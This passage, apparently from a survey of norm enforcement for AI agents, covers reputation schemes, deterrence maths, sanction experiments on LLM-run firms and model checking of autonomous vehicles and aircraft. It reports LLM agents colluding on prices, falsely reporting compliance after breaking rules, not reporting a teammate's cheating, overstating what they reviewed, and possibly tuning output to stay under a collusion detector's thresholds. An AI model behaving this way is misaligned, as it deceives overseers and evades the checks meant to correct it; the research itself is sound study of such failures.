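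The escalating formula also heavily penalizes honest agents that file many reports over time. An agent that has filed 1,000 reports, of which the checker rejected 50, has a reputation of about 0.20, slightly lower than the 5/24 (about 0.21) of the agent that lied half the time. Simulations of 15 rounds are probably too short to show this problem, but a permanent institution would need some way for old mistakes to expire.

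### How well the repairs worked

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by tracking the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed. They turned this into a score, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random and higher is better.

| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score | Conditions ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes the target | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
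| Check each report | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Also remove reporters whose reports fail | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| Reputation, equal weighting | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
| Reputation, escalating penalties | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

The escalating version ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 conditions, and its lowest score was better than the lowest score of any other mechanism. In 8 of the 12, it also needed less checking than the version that checks every report. Removing reporters whose reports failed came first more often, in five of the six conditions where the prompt hinted at abuse or ordered it, but it did worse than chance against the specially trained agents in the chatbot setting. Escalation is therefore the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of agents will join.

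Small differences between scores mean little. Ye and Steinhardt tested penalty factors of 1, 3, 5 and 7, using four seeds each, and the scores in one chatbot condition were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64. They attribute peaks like the 6.61 to chance.

The scores also depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as a violation. Ye and Steinhardt compared this judge with a more expensive one, and the two agreed on 81% to 89% of the agents. The cheaper judge missed between a fifth and a quarter of the agents that the other flagged, so some of the agents it counted as compliant had probably broken a norm. The cheaper judge was also given the agents' written reasoning, while the checker that handled reports was given only their actions, so some violations may have been undetectable for the checker in Bulling and colleagues' sense.

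Every agent was either good or bad, and none tried to manipulate the checker directly. Removal was the only penalty, so the results don't show how large a penalty should be. Agents also couldn't join partway through. In an open system, an agent with a ruined reputation could return under a new name and start again at 2/3. The token scheme prevents this by giving newcomers nothing.

### Violations that nobody reports

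Agents may also fail to report real violations, so the absence of a report is weak evidence that no violation occurred. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested teams of agents on coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In 140 teams, a scripted teammate announced in the team chat that it had cheated to pass a test. The two Claude models mentioned this in 87% to 97% of their final reports, and the five other models did so in at most 20%. Of those five, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message, but the other four usually did. Telling agents that a human auditor reviewed the chat made no reliable difference to how often they mentioned the cheating (31%, compared with 29% otherwise). The agents were not told to report on teammates, so an explicit duty to do so might have had more effect.

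Agents assigned to look for violations may not check all the evidence. In a task from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), an agent reviews its teammates' test logs, one of which has had entries deleted to hide a forbidden edit. In larger teams, some reviewers made a claim about all the logs after opening only some of them. This failure was most pronounced in the two Claude models tested. In control runs, frontier models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, so an institution could reduce the problem by recording which logs a reviewer has opened.

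Agents' own reports are not a dependable substitute for observing their conduct. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) classifies the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. The six models with the most violations each disclosed them in fewer than half of the cases examined, while the other six each disclosed them in most. An institution that relied on self-reports from these models would therefore miss most violations by the six that broke rules most often.

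## Sanctions that make compliance pay

No monitor catches every violation, so the penalties for those it catches have to outweigh the gains from all violations, including the ones it misses.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that entering the crossing without a reservation is worth G to a car, that the monitor detects the violation with probability p, and that the owner then pays a penalty S. A car that enters gains G − pS on average, and a car that waits gains nothing. A self-interested car therefore complies if

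pS ≥ G.

If an agent gains 100 by breaking a rule and the chance of detection is 0.2, the penalty must be at least 500 to remove the expected profit. A fine of 400 costs the violator 80 per attempt on average, leaving an average profit of 20.

Institutions also punish innocent agents, for example when a camera misreads a number plate or a rival files a false report. If a compliant car has probability q of paying the penalty, waiting costs it qS on average, and the condition becomes

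(p − q)S ≥ G.

A 0.1 chance of wrongful punishment therefore doubles the required penalty, from 500 to 1,000. If the institution punishes compliant agents as often as violators, no penalty is large enough, because obeying the rule doesn't reduce an agent's chance of being punished.

| Chance of penalty for a violator | Chance of penalty for a compliant agent | Smallest sufficient penalty | Average cost to a compliant agent |
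|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 556 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 250 | 25 |

Raising the penalty is a poor substitute for improving the monitor. With a penalty of 1,000, a car that always obeys loses an average of 100 per crossing to mistaken penalties. That equals the gain from a violation, and the car's owner may well choose another road.

The calculation assumes that agents know roughly how likely detection is, care about what they would lose, and can pay the fine. For an owner with only 300 to lose, a fine of 1,000 deters no more than a fine of 300.

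A fixed fine also gives an agent that has decided to break a rule no reason to limit the violation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) draws on a price-fixing model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, fixed fines alone don't change the price a cartel settles on, because the cartel pays the same fine for a small overcharge as for a large one. Damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price.

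### Designing for every equilibrium

Whether an agent gains by breaking a norm often depends on what the other agents do. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, a designer chooses the rules of a game so that self-interested players bring about the outcome the designer wants. Bulling and Dastani apply this idea to norms in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*.

One approach models the environment as a transition system in which each step depends on what all the agents do at once. The designer adds two kinds of rule. A counts-as rule marks certain states as violations, such as a car being parked without a paid ticket. A sanction rule attaches a consequence, such as a fine of 50 euros. Each agent has a list of temporal formulas, each with a utility, and a run is worth the utility of the first formula on the list that it satisfies. For example, a driver might put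 "I park and never pay a fine" first and "I park" second. Adding fines to some states therefore changes which runs the agents prefer. A sanction rule can also work as regimentation, by changing a state so that an action becomes impossible.

The designer then specifies the desired behaviour, f(γ), for each combination of preferences γ that the agents might have. A set of norms and sanctions implements f if, for every γ, every Nash equilibrium of the resulting game produces a run that satisfies f(γ).

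The requirement about every equilibrium is stricter than the deterrence condition. In Ågotnes and colleagues' example of two agents sharing a resource, each agent gains 1 by keeping the resource while the other hands it over. Suppose the pay-offs are money and an agent that keeps the resource pays an expected fine of x.

| Pay-offs (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 2 hands over | Agent 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
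| Agent 1 hands over | 2, 2 | 0, 3 − x |
| Agent 1 keeps | 3 − x, 0 | −x, −x |

When x is exactly 1, the expected fine equals the gain, so the deterrence condition holds and both agents handing over is an equilibrium. But there is another equilibrium in which agent 1 hands over and agent 2 keeps, because agent 2 gets 2 either way and agent 1 would do worse by keeping too. The equilibrium in which both hand over is the only one only when x is greater than 1.

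Bulling and Dastani study two decision problems:

- **Checking:** does a given set of norms and sanctions implement the desired behaviour? This is Π₂ᴾ-complete. The answer is yes if, *for every* combination of plans, either the run is acceptable or *there is* an agent that would do better by switching plans.
- **Existence:** is there any set of norms and sanctions that would work? This is Σ₃ᴾ-complete, because it puts another "there is" in front of the checking problem.

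An NP-complete problem, such as finding a useful social law, has only one such layer, and computer scientists believe that each extra layer makes a problem harder. In *Norm-based mechanism design*, Bulling and Dastani (2016) extend the work with a language for programming such environments and point out that related problems are about as hard.

The definition has a loophole because norms satisfy it automatically if they produce a game with no Nash equilibrium, which can happen when each agent has to follow a fixed plan. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* separates a designer's aim of creating at least one equilibrium with the desired behaviour from the aim of removing every equilibrium without it. It also accounts for what norms cost the institution. Some restrictions, such as a barrier, are mostly a one-time cost, while others, such as having a person review footage, cost something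 every time they apply.

Bulling and Dastani concede that their mechanism is very powerful, because its sanctions can change any fact that the agents care about. They suggest restricting it to certain facts, which would make it more like a real institution. They also show how to model agents that don't respond to sanctions, by giving them preferences that don't depend on anything the sanctions change. Ghoroghi's program with no representation of money would be one such agent.

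### How an agent weighs a fine against a goal

The deterrence condition describes an agent that compares expected gains and losses, but many agents decide in other ways. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the designs for BDI agents and some related ones. A driverless taxi can illustrate how four of these designs work. The taxi will lose a fare worth 100 unless it enters the junction without a reservation, and if it does, it has a 0.2 chance of being detected and fined 400.

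- A BOID agent, whose name adds obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires, settles conflicts by a fixed order of priority. A selfish one puts its desires first and enters. A socially responsible one puts its obligations first and waits.
- An NBDI agent discards any desire that conflicts with a norm it has adopted, so it waits.
- A Nu-BDI agent marks the steps of each plan that a norm affects, ranks the plans, and picks the one that violates the norms least. It would enter only if its other plans were worse, such as driving along the pavement.
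- An agent designed by Fagundes and colleagues calculates the expected utility of each option, including the chance of detection. Entering is worth 100 − 80 = 20, so it enters. If the fine were 600, it would wait.

Only the last agent behaves as the deterrence condition predicts. Raising the fine to 4,000 would not change how either BOID agent behaves, because their priorities are fixed. An institution that admits agents built by strangers therefore cannot predict a fine's effect from the arithmetic alone.

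Yan and colleagues also extend a programming language for norms so that agents can reason about sanctions separately from the norms they support. In their example, a norm gives an agent, Alice, three seconds to achieve a goal. If she fails, a sanction rule creates a fine unless she is in an emergency. Another norm obliges a second agent, Bob, to apply the fine within two seconds, and if he doesn't, a further rule calls for his removal from the system. The exception for emergencies answers King's objection that rigid rules ignore them, and Bob's duty is a reaction norm with its own penalty. Sanctions can also follow compliance, so the designer can use rewards.

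### Revising the penalty at run time

A designer rarely knows how much a violation is worth to each agent, so the first fine is likely to be wrong. Yan and colleagues adopt a process in which agents can take on five jobs. A detector notices relevant actions, an evaluator decides whether they deserve a sanction, and an executor applies it. A controller checks whether the sanction changed the agent's later behaviour, and a legislator uses that record to rewrite the norms and sanctions.

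*Reasoning about Norms Revision* treats sanctions as fines of different sizes, so a revision can make a sanction stricter or milder without changing the rest of the norm. Suppose the junction starts with a fine of 300. Cars that gain 100 from a violation face an expected loss of 60, so they keep entering unlawfully until the fine reaches 500. Violations may also continue because a camera has failed or because the cars ignore fines altogether, and in either case the institution could keep raising the fine without effect. The controller therefore needs an estimate of how many violations go undetected.

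Researchers have worked on automating such revisions for some time. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (2023) cites a 2009 paper by Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira on adaptive deterrence sanctions and a 2020 paper by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz on revising sanctions at run time. Alechina and colleagues' token scheme instead keeps violations rare by changing how often volunteers check for them.

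### Sanctions in a simulated market

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested sanctions on firms run by language models, in the companion paper to *Institutional AI*. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Their market had two firms and two products, A and B. The firms couldn't communicate, but each saw the market's recent history and kept its own notes.

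The experiment follows one that Lin and colleagues published in 2024. Under that study's costs and demand, one firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, the other has the opposite costs, and each product sells for 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the total output of that product. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price is about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it makes 60 units, the price rises to $70, and it earns $1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about $356 more a round, at the customers' expense.

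In one condition the firms had no rules beyond those of the market. In another, their prompts contained a written prohibition on collusion, on dividing the market and on restricting output. In the third, a program looked for four patterns: firms changing output in the same direction at once, outputs that stay nearly identical, high concentration, and specialisation by one firm. When it found evidence of collusion, the institution moved the firm up a ladder:

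1. A warning is public but costs nothing.
2. A fine takes 35% of the firm's profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200.
3. A suspension stops the firm from producing anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

A firm can recover from every sanction. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined firm can return to good standing by keeping a clean record or earning credits. A firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds of recovery and can spend it to lower its fine by one level. The institution gives no relief while the market remains too concentrated. Every round, each firm receives a notice with its own status, its rival's status, and advice on how to recover.

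As fines escalate, a lower chance of being fined is enough to deter a firm. A firm that earns $1,800 by dividing the market loses $630 to a fine at the lowest rate, so the chance of a fine in each round must be at least 56% to cancel the gain of $356. At the highest rate, 20% is enough. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition as pS ≥ Δπ, but their Δπ is the gain from one round, while p is the chance of sanctions over a whole monitoring window. If the window lasts several rounds, Δπ should include the gain from all of them, so the condition as written sets the required expected fine too low.

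The experiment had six configurations. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two models. Each configuration had 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 per condition. The collusion tier, a score from 0 to 4, measures how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their competitive levels.

| Outcome | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
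|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

The threat of sanctions alone was not enough. The institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also rejected 244 requests for a suspension because the firms had not kept up the collusion long enough.

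The fines may not account for the whole effect either. The notices included advice to diversify across products, which was more specific than the written prohibition, and no condition had notices without fines.

Garra provides some evidence that penalties can work even if agents aren't warned about them. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds, and Garra scored the average price so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a monopolist would charge. The score was 0.57 when the prompt told the agents not to undermine profitability. A warning that a regulator was watching lowered it to 0.24. In another condition, Garra gave no warning but deducted damages for overcharging from the firms' profits, and the score fell to 0.08. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and their notes contain no clear sign that they knew about the regulator. Each condition had only seven runs.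 Adding a third seller that chose random prices near the competitive level worked even better, but it also changes the market.

Small fines are less effective. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a similar pricing market in which a language model acting as a "warden" set the fines. Average prices fell only from 1.67 to 1.64, still above the competitive price of 1.47. The fines were generally a few per cent of profit, while collusion supplied about 18% of the firms' profit, so the fines probably did not meet the deterrence condition.

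### Why the written prohibition failed

The written prohibition had almost no effect in the Cournot market, but the POLIS study found no violations under a detailed prompt. The two experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain the different results.

| | POLIS delegation task | Cournot market |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | sending a restricted file to another organisation without authority | collusion, market division, restricting output |
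| Extra profit from a breach | 1 point more than the 9 available with approval | up to about $356 a round on top of $1,444 |
| Length | at most six actions | repeated rounds (50 in the original study) |
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The forbidden act was much clearer in the POLIS study than in the Cournot prohibition, because a file either crosses to the other organisation or it doesn't. The detailed POLIS prompt also listed operations that do not lift the restriction, such as summarising and translating, and told the model to use the internal route or ask for approval. The Cournot prohibition banned "specialising on specific products while ceding others to competitors", but it also told each firm to maximise its own profit. A competitive firm already makes about 64% of all the units of its cheaper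 product, so the firms could not tell from the text how much specialisation was too much.

The POLIS study's own results support this explanation, since the same models broke the rule under the short prompt but never under the detailed one. Pay-offs also mattered, but only under the short prompt, which stated the rule less explicitly. There, each step up in temptation added about four percentage points to the violation rate.

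The POLIS model also had little to gain by breaking the rule, whereas firms under the Cournot prohibition had no lawful way to earn the profits of a divided market. Repetition may have made this worse by giving the firms time to discover that specialising was profitable and to record it in their notes. None of these experiments varied the number of rounds while keeping the written rule the same.

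The effect of a rule depends heavily on the model. In *More than Independent* (2026), groups of 16 agents could share answers, though their prompt forbade it. Removing the rule raised collusion in 8 of 14 models, by 7 to 55 percentage points, lowered it in two and made no difference in four. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded when the rule was in place, but did so in 55% of their chances without it. Gemma 3 27B colluded in 73% of its chances with the rule and less often without it. The wording was the same for every model, so a rule that works on one may fail on another.

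A weak model may also misapply a prohibition. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports that telling a small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion raised its average price from 1.67 to 1.90, close to the monopoly price of 1.93. The firms' profits fell, so the instruction seems to have made the model worse at pricing. Similar prompts steered GPT-5.4 away from collusion more effectively.

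No experiment has isolated why the POLIS and Cournot results differ. A direct test would put the same models in the same market and vary the wording, the profit from a breach and the number of rounds one at a time. Until then, the safest reading is that written rules can work for some models when the forbidden act is easy to recognise and a lawful alternative is nearly as profitable.

### Competing, or staying below the threshold

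The sanctions made the Cournot firms look more competitive, but the institution penalised concentration and specialisation, which are also what the collusion tier measures. Firms could therefore have improved their score by learning what triggered the penalties. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds.

The recovery limit is loose enough to allow this. The concentration index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, so it is 0.5 when two firms split a product equally and 1 when one firm has it all. With the costs and demand above, competition gives about 0.54, but the institution allows relief at 0.65 or below. A firm can hold 77% of its cheaper product and still qualify, although that division counts as strong collusion on the study's own scale. If all the runs used those costs and that demand, average concentration was about 0.63 under sanctions,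 compared with 0.80 without rules. One would expect this drop if firms cut back only until the penalties stopped, but the evidence is weak because the runs varied widely and about three quarters of them scored below strong collusion.

Firms could also collude without the score showing it. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each product. The price is $70, as high as in a divided market, and each firm earns $1,500, which is more than the $1,444 it would earn by competing. But neither firm specialises and both products are evenly split, so the score is 0, meaning no evidence of collusion. The detector might still detect that the firms' outputs were identical. Profits fell by about 16% under sanctions, but the fines account for part of that, so profits don't show what happened either.

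A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and infer collusion when a firm specialises simply because one product is cheaper for it to make. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) proposes testing for the enforcement that defines collusion, instead of inferring collusion from market outcomes. In the Cournot market, a researcher could make one firm expand into its rival's product and check whether the rival retaliates.

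Garra's experiment measured prices directly, and its firms overcharged less than they profitably could have. Under the regulator's formula, two firms that held the monopoly price would each pay about 16 a round in damages for an extra profit of about 11. If they raised prices two-fifths of the way to the monopoly level, they would each pay about 2 and gain nearly 7. But the average price rose less than a tenth of the way to the monopoly level. One possible reason is that these agents didn't know the formula and so had no threshold to aim for, whereas the Cournot firms received a notice every round describing the patterns the institution was looking for.

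## Proving that an agent's program follows the rules

An institution can fine a car only after it has broken a rule. The manufacturer has the car's program, so before selling the car it can try to prove that the program never chooses to break the rule. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues have built tools for such proofs and used them on programs for cars, aircraft and satellites.

### How a model checker works

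Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, explain model checking with a small program. The program picks a whole number x from 1 to 4 at random. It then adds 1 if x is below 2, subtracts 1 if x is above 2, and repeats until x is 2. The requirement is ◇(x = 2), meaning that x is 2 at some moment. There are four possible runs: (2), (1, 2), (3, 2) and (4, 3, 2). The checker searches them for one that satisfies the opposite, □(x ≠ 2), and finds none, so the requirement holds. Had it found one, it would have printed that run as a counterexample to show the programmer how the fault arises.

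Many model checkers search a simplified description of a program, so someone also has to show that the description matches the code. Program model checking avoids this step by running the code itself. Java PathFinder, a tool from NASA, runs Java programs on a modified virtual machine that records every choice. When one run ends, the tool goes back to a choice with an untried option and continues from there. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends Java PathFinder to BDI agents.

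AJPF also adds operators to temporal logic so that a property can cover an agent's reasons for an action as well as the action itself. B(a, f) means that agent a believes f, G(a, f) that it has f as a goal, I(a, f) that it intends f, and D(a, f) that it does f.

### A junction rule as a formula

Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers to give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and not to cross or join a road until there is a safe gap. Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, programmed a car to follow this rule and the next two, which cover stop signs and give-way signs. They wrote the program in Gwendolen. Simplified, four of the car's plans are:

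| Trigger | Condition | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| it has looked for road users | it believes there is one | adds the belief "busy" and waits |
| it has waited | it believes there is a road user | looks again |
| it has looked again | it believes there is no road user | adds the belief "free", deletes "busy" and checks for a gap |
| it has found a safe gap | it believes there is no road user | enters |

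One property they checked is that the car never enters while it believes the junction is busy:

□(D(car, enter) → ¬B(car, busy))

The researchers wrote a small Java environment to simulate the road for AJPF. It chooses at random which sign the car detects, whether there is a road user and whether there is a safe gap. AJPF explores every option at each random choice. It covered 703 states in six seconds and found no violation.

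Suppose the programmer had forgotten to delete "busy" in the third plan. AJPF would then report a run like this one:

1. The car sees a pedestrian, adds the belief "busy" and waits.
2. It looks again and sees nobody. It adds "free" but keeps "busy".
3. It finds a safe gap and enters.

The formula is false at step 3 because the car enters while it still believes "busy". The pedestrian has gone, so nobody is in danger in this run, and someone watching a test drive would notice nothing wrong. But the car now believes that the junction is both busy and free, and any other plan that relies on "busy" could go wrong.

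A successful check is only as informative as its formula. Alves and colleagues verified twelve properties with AJPF, but two of them, as printed, reveal nothing about the plans. They are meant to show that the car applies the right rule for the sign it sees, and they have this form:

(B(car, sign) ∧ B(car, stopped)) → □G(car, enter under the rule for that sign)

Without a □ in front, the formula applies only to the first moment of a run. The car has not yet stopped then, so the "if" part is false and the formula is true whatever the plans do.

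The environment is also very simple, a grid of nine squares with one car that has no speed or trajectory. The study covers three of the Highway Code's fourteen junction rules. Alves and colleagues kept the grid small partly because model checking scales badly with grid size. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) formalises the same rules in a logic that represents lanes and the space each road user occupies, so it can express whether the paths of a car and a pedestrian cross. Its model of acceleration and braking is still very abstract.

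### Decisions instead of outcomes

Distances and speeds can take infinitely many values, so no checker could try them all. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, therefore recommend a hybrid design. A control system handles continuous tasks such as steering, and a small agent makes the high-level choices, such as whether to enter a junction. The control system reduces its measurements to simple facts before passing them to the agent. For example, if an aircraft's sensor detects another aircraft 541.2 feet away, the agent may receive only the belief that the separation is safe. The agent either has that belief or doesn't, so AJPF can check both cases.

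The proof covers what the agent decides given its beliefs, and leaves out what then happens in the world. Fisher and colleagues express the general requirement as

B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬Iφ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

They give two reasons for stopping there. First, no model of the world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. Second, people judge each other in a similar way, treating a driver who made a careful decision on poor information differently from one who knowingly caused danger. When regulators certify an aircraft, they usually assume that the pilot will try to keep it safe. If a BDI agent replaces the pilot, an engineer can check that assumption.

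Fisher and colleagues, for example, proved that whenever a satellite believes it has left its path, it eventually forms an intention to return. They proved this rather than that the satellite always stays on its path, which nobody can prove because a broken fuel line may push it off. They also tried and failed to prove that the satellite would always get back, and in doing so found several bugs. In one, a message that arrived during a repair could make the satellite try to move to two places at once.

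Sensors can give the agent false beliefs, so Fisher and colleagues argue that the accuracy of the beliefs needs its own evidence, which engineers can combine with the proof. In one example, they proved that a rescue robot leaves an area only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The robot may still miss someone under the rubble. But if tests establish that its sensors detect every survivor, engineers can conclude, with no more certainty than the tests provide, that the robot leaves only after finding someone or when the area really is empty.

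### Unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

Pilots must follow the Rules of the Air, so these are a natural starting point for certifying an aircraft without a pilot on board. Fisher and colleagues began with three rules, including these two:

□(B approaching → B direction(right))

□((B turning ∧ B near aerodrome ∧ ¬B told otherwise) → ¬B direction(right))

The first rule requires the aircraft to turn right if another approaches head-on. The second forbids right turns near an aerodrome unless air traffic control has told the aircraft otherwise. Without that instruction, an aircraft turning near an aerodrome cannot satisfy both rules when another approaches head-on. The agent passed both checks, so it never believed that all these conditions held at once in the simulated environment. Writing the rules as formulas exposes the conflict at the design stage, whereas a human pilot might notice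 it only in the air.

Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, extended the work to 23 properties. Some come from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about good airmanship, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. The number overstates the variety, because three separate rules about avoiding other aircraft became the same formula:

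□(B intruder → ◇B emergency avoidance)

This formula no longer mentions turning right. Webster and colleagues assume that the route planner, a separate program, will choose a route to the right and that the flight controls will follow it. The ◇ also sets no deadline, so an agent that started to avoid the other aircraft only after hitting it would satisfy the formula.

One check found a bug. The agent was supposed to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level, so that it would not confuse an old reading with a new one. AJPF found a counterexample after 28 states, in 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The agent asked for its fuel level three times during a mission but deleted the answer only twice. With two readings in memory, it might have approved a route that it did not have enough fuel to fly. Flight simulations had missed the bug because the simulated aircraft always carried plenty of fuel.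 The researchers added the missing deletion and repeated the check, which took almost two hours and covered 365 states. It took longer because AJPF stops at the first counterexample but must search every run to establish that there is none.

Checking a rule about distance, such as the ban on flying within 500 feet of another aircraft, requires more than yes-or-no beliefs. Webster and colleagues therefore put a simple physical model inside the checker, with one aircraft flying straight at the other. They varied the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the rule held every time.

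They also compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With the longest sensor range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in the simulator. The model had assumed that aircraft could change direction instantly, and using a realistic rate of turn reduced its figure to 929 feet. The model still overstates the separation by 109 feet, although the simulator's figure is well above the limit.

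A more detailed environment can also make a proof less general. If the sensor alert is modelled simply as on or off, AJPF checks the agent's response in both cases. In a physical model where no aircraft approaches head-on, the alert never turns on, so AJPF never checks the agent's response to it. Webster and colleagues suggest using several environments with different levels of detail.

### Dividing the proof for a platoon

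The number of cases grows quickly as an agent receives more information. Ten independent yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. The problem is worse when several agents send each other messages.

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) reports this problem for platoons, in which vehicles automatically follow a lead vehicle driven by a human. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle asks the leader, which tells another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres and then sends the joining vehicle an agreement. The joining vehicle must not start changing lanes until it believes it has received that agreement. AJPF took around 12 hours to verify this for a single vehicle, and checking the whole platoon in the same way was infeasible. AJPF also could not handle timing.

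Kamali and colleagues therefore divided the proof into two parts:

1. AJPF checks each agent's actual code against the properties about beliefs. The surroundings in this check have no time limits, so "a reply arrives within three seconds" becomes "a reply arrives eventually".
2. UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, checks the timing of the whole platoon. Each agent in this check is reduced to the messages and commands it sends and receives.

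They proved that if both checks succeed, the complete system has both kinds of property. Removing time limits from the surroundings only adds possible runs, so any property that holds in every run without the limits also holds in every run with them. The theorem also requires that no single property mix beliefs with timing, as "within five seconds the car believes that it has joined" does.

UPPAAL checked a leader and three followers in less than three seconds. The check found that a vehicle that completes the joining procedure takes between 50 and 90 seconds. The researchers built the UPPAAL model by hand, so the combined proof also depends on the model matching the code. They tested this by extracting formulas from the model and verifying them on the code. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added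 a third part for space, in which a vehicle claims room in the next lane and turns the claim into a reservation once it decides that moving is safe.

Even with the verification divided, the team proved properties only for code that had no procedures for delayed messages, such as dissolving the platoon if the delay becomes too long. When the team added these procedures, AJPF could no longer verify any property, even for one vehicle. The proof therefore does not cover how the platoon responds when communication breaks down.

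### Verifying an organisation and its members

Huget and colleagues checked the specification of an electronic institution before any agent joined it. Such a check can find a scene that no agent can leave, but it treats the agents as black boxes, so it cannot show whether a particular agent will do its job.

Later work put the institution's rules into the program that the checker runs. In *Orwell's Nightmare for Agents?*, Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer present a language for programming an organisation as a separate entity that monitors, regiments and sanctions its members. In *On the Semantics*, Astefanoaei, Dastani and colleagues use a model checker to test whether a system enforces or regiments its norms. In *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations* (2009), Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer built a language for norms into the framework that contains AJPF. The members can be written in several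 BDI languages, and a designer can verify properties of both the members and the organisation. At the junction, a designer could check the manager's program together with the cars' programs if the manufacturers shared their code.

Jensen (2015), in *Model Checking AORTA*, takes the member's side. AORTA is a component that lets an existing agent reason about an organisation's roles and obligations. On each cycle it does three things:

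1. It checks which of the agent's obligations have started, been met or been violated. For example, borrowing a library book starts a duty to return it.
2. It lists the agent's options, such as taking on a role, pursuing an objective, or passing on information that another member needs.
3. It chooses at most one option and acts on it.

Jensen added two operators to AJPF's property language. Org(a, f) means that f is among agent a's beliefs about the organisation, and Opt(a, f) means that f is one of its options. The test case has two agents writing a scientific paper, with Alice as editor and Bob as writer. One property is that whenever Alice is obliged to write the abstract, she eventually believes that she has written it:

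□(Org(alice, obliged to write abstract) → ◇B(alice, abstract written))

AJPF verified this in just under nine minutes over 251 states. It took 40 seconds and 11 states to correctly reject the claim that Alice eventually becomes a writer.

Alice's plan for writing the abstract only adds the belief that the abstract is written. Jensen simplified it on purpose because the experiment was about coordination. The proof shows that the agents take up their roles, adopt their obligations and tell each other when they finish, but not that they write anything. Jensen also notes that the property language cannot express general requirements, such as that every objective reaches an agent able to achieve it, so the designer has to write them out for each organisation.

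The number of states is a poor guide to how long a check will take, as the AJPF results show.

| Program | States | Time for one property |
|---|---|---|
| Car at a junction | 703 | 6 to 10 seconds |
| Unmanned aircraft, with the fuel bug | 28 | 5 min 41 s |
| Unmanned aircraft, corrected | 365 | 1 h 58 min 46 s |
| Vehicle in a platoon | not given | about 12 hours |
| Two agents writing a paper | 6 to 251 | 14 s to 13 min 10 s |

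The researchers used different computers, but the programs also do very different amounts of work between states. AJPF executed about 1.7 billion instructions for the corrected aircraft and at most 45 million for the car, although the car had more states. Saving the states can help when there are many properties to check. Jensen's program took about ten minutes to generate all 251 states, and the check on the abstract then took about a tenth of a second.

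### Checks while the agent runs

Proofs made in advance depend on assumptions about sensors and surroundings that may be false. Run-time verification partly makes up for this by monitoring what the system actually does. It follows only one run, so the number of possible runs doesn't matter, but it can detect a violation only after it happens.

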